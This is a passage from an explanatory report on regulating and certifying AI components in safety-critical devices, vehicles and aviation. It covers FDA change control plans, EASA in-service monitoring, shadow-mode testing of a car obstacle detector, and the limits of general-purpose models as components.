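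Agreeing on the test in advance stops a manufacturer from lowering the pass mark after a disappointing result. But the manufacturer runs the test itself, and the FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under the plan when it considers a later submission. Repeated attempts can also make a fixed test less reliable. If each inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team independently tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will prevent developers from learning too much about reused test data.

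Plans are optional, and each applies only to the device version the FDA authorised it with, as the agency's staff explained in the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again for the new version.

A similar plan for the obstacle detector could cover retraining and new cameras above a stated minimum quality, but not the move to automatic braking, because that changes the intended use.

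### Checking assumptions in service

A change control plan helps only if someone notices that the conditions have changed. EASA's continuous safety assessment is meant to detect such changes. European aviation rules already require in-service problems to be collected and investigated, which can lead to an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. For AI, EASA also requires applicants to decide what data to record, and to define measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design assumptions still hold. The data should include near misses and reveal gradual losses of safety margin. One way to evaluate such losses is to update the original safety assessment with in-service data.

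Suppose the obstacle detector has the same day and night miss rates as the earlier pedestrian detector, and its designers assumed that 20% of encounters would happen at night. If that share rises to 30%, the overall miss rate rises by about 45%. The team could set a threshold of 25% for the night share in any month and check it with little more than the time stamps of encounters.

The miss rates are harder to check, because a detector that misses a person records no detection to investigate. The team could search for moments when the driver braked hard without a warning, or when the radar found something the camera did not. This would still leave out people whom the camera, radar and driver all missed.

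EASA leaves the thresholds to the applicant and expects good practice to emerge from experience. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators. This gap is serious because a threshold only protects people if someone also decides what happens when the system crosses it. The detector's plan, for example, might require the carmaker to switch off the function at night until new tests are complete.

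Authorities differ more sharply on models that update themselves. EASA does not currently accept them in safety-related systems. According to the Witwatersrand study, the FAA's roadmap gives them extra oversight through monitoring in service. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates in a change control plan and suggests that manufacturers clearly limit how far the updates can go. It also asks whether manufacturers have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

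### What shadow mode can and cannot reveal

Before the carmaker lets the detector trigger the brakes, it can run the braking function in shadow mode. The software processes live camera images but only records when it would brake, while the driver controls the car. This gathers evidence from real traffic without exposing anyone to the new function's mistakes.

Shadow mode is particularly good at finding false alarms. If 100 cars each drive 2,000 hours in shadow mode without one unnecessary decision to brake hard, the zero-failure rule supports a false-alarm rate below 1.5 per 100,000 hours. The result does not depend on a simulator, because the roads, weather and camera are real, but it holds only if the test cars drive in the same mix of conditions as customers' cars will.

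Misses are harder to measure, partly because the driver often acts first. Suppose the detector has to find a pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead for the car to stop in time, but the driver brakes at 40 metres, before the detector has reacted. The recording can't show whether the detector would have found the pedestrian by 25 metres at the original speed. If the team leaves out such cases, it loses some of the most informative encounters, but if it counts them as misses, it may underrate the detector.

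Shadow mode is also a form of open-loop testing, because the model's decisions never change what happens next. It cannot show whether the brakes respond correctly, how the car behind reacts, or whether the detector loses sight of the pedestrian when the car's nose dips under braking. Drivers in a shadow trial have no reason to rely on the new function, so the trial cannot show whether relying on it would make them less attentive. For changed devices, the FDA similarly asks whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users have to interact with the device.

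A team can fill some of these gaps by testing with dummies on a track, then making a limited release in which the car brakes only gently. Before each step, the team still needs enough evidence that the step is safe. Drivers may take months to start relying on the system, so the carmaker has to keep checking for reliance after release.

### General-purpose models as components

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks that its supplier never tested individually. Suppose the carmaker replaces its detector with a general-purpose model that interprets images and text. The camera, the brakes and the required miss rate stay the same, but much of the evidence about the model is no longer available.

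The original detector had a defined operational design domain, but the general-purpose model accepts almost any image or question. The carmaker can restrict its use of the model to fixed questions about images of the road ahead, and test the model on those. This works less well for a component that has to accept free text, because nobody can list all the situations that users might describe.

The carmaker also can't inspect the training data. EASA maintains that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The carmaker can't check whether the data cover snow, contain wrong labels or include its public test images. If they do include those images, a good score might partly reflect memorisation. Newly recorded, private test images would avoid this problem, but they would not show why the model fails.

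If the supplier hosts the model and changes its weights, the carmaker gets a retrained model even if it did not want one. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 after each monthly update, the carmaker would need about 3,000 fresh test cases every month, with no misses. An FDA-style plan would be difficult to write because the carmaker does not control the retraining. A contract that guarantees a fixed version, or a copy of the weights on the car's own computer, would prevent unannounced updates, but the carmaker would still know little about the training data.

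As of 2026, aviation rules have no established route for such components. The second issue of EASA's guidance includes large language models in its longer-term scope but leaves them for later issues. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's first rule proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. The proposed third issue of the guidance adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. AVweb reported in September that research into language models was on the programme of an EASA conference. The FDA's guidance on change control plans is meant to apply to all AI-enabled devices, but its questions about data and retraining are largely written for manufacturers that can account for both.

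#### Low-criticality roles or strong safeguards

Given these gaps, one view is that general-purpose models should have only low-criticality roles. Under EASA's approach to tools, for example, an engineer could use an unqualified language model to draft test cases if people independently checked every draft. The argument is that a developer who cannot describe the training data or the full range of inputs cannot meet many learning-assurance objectives. Careful testing can establish a modest failure rate for a fixed version, but higher-criticality roles require more than that.

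The opposing view is that a strong safeguard makes much of the missing evidence unnecessary. In the Simplex example, a language model could choose the drone's route, and the verified controller would still stop the drone before the boundary. EASA already accepts separate safeguards to make up for some gaps in learning assurance, but its limits on criticality would still apply.

The choice between these views depends on whether the evidence for the safeguard depends on how the model behaves. The drone's boundary protection works for any command the model could give, so the evidence for it remains valid when the supplier updates the model. But the value of the radar behind the car's detector depends on which people the model misses. Each update can change that, so the carmaker would have to measure again how often the radar misses people the model has missed.

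Safeguards that work whatever the model outputs are easiest to build for actions with clear physical limits, such as speed, position or pressure, and much harder to build for perception and advice. If a language model summarises airport notices for a pilot and leaves out a closed runway, the summary may look normal. Conventional software could compare it with a coded list of closures, but could not check for every important fact that appears only in the notices' free text. The case for giving models higher-criticality roles is therefore convincing when a model proposes a route inside an enforced boundary, but weak when it detects whether someone is standing in the road.
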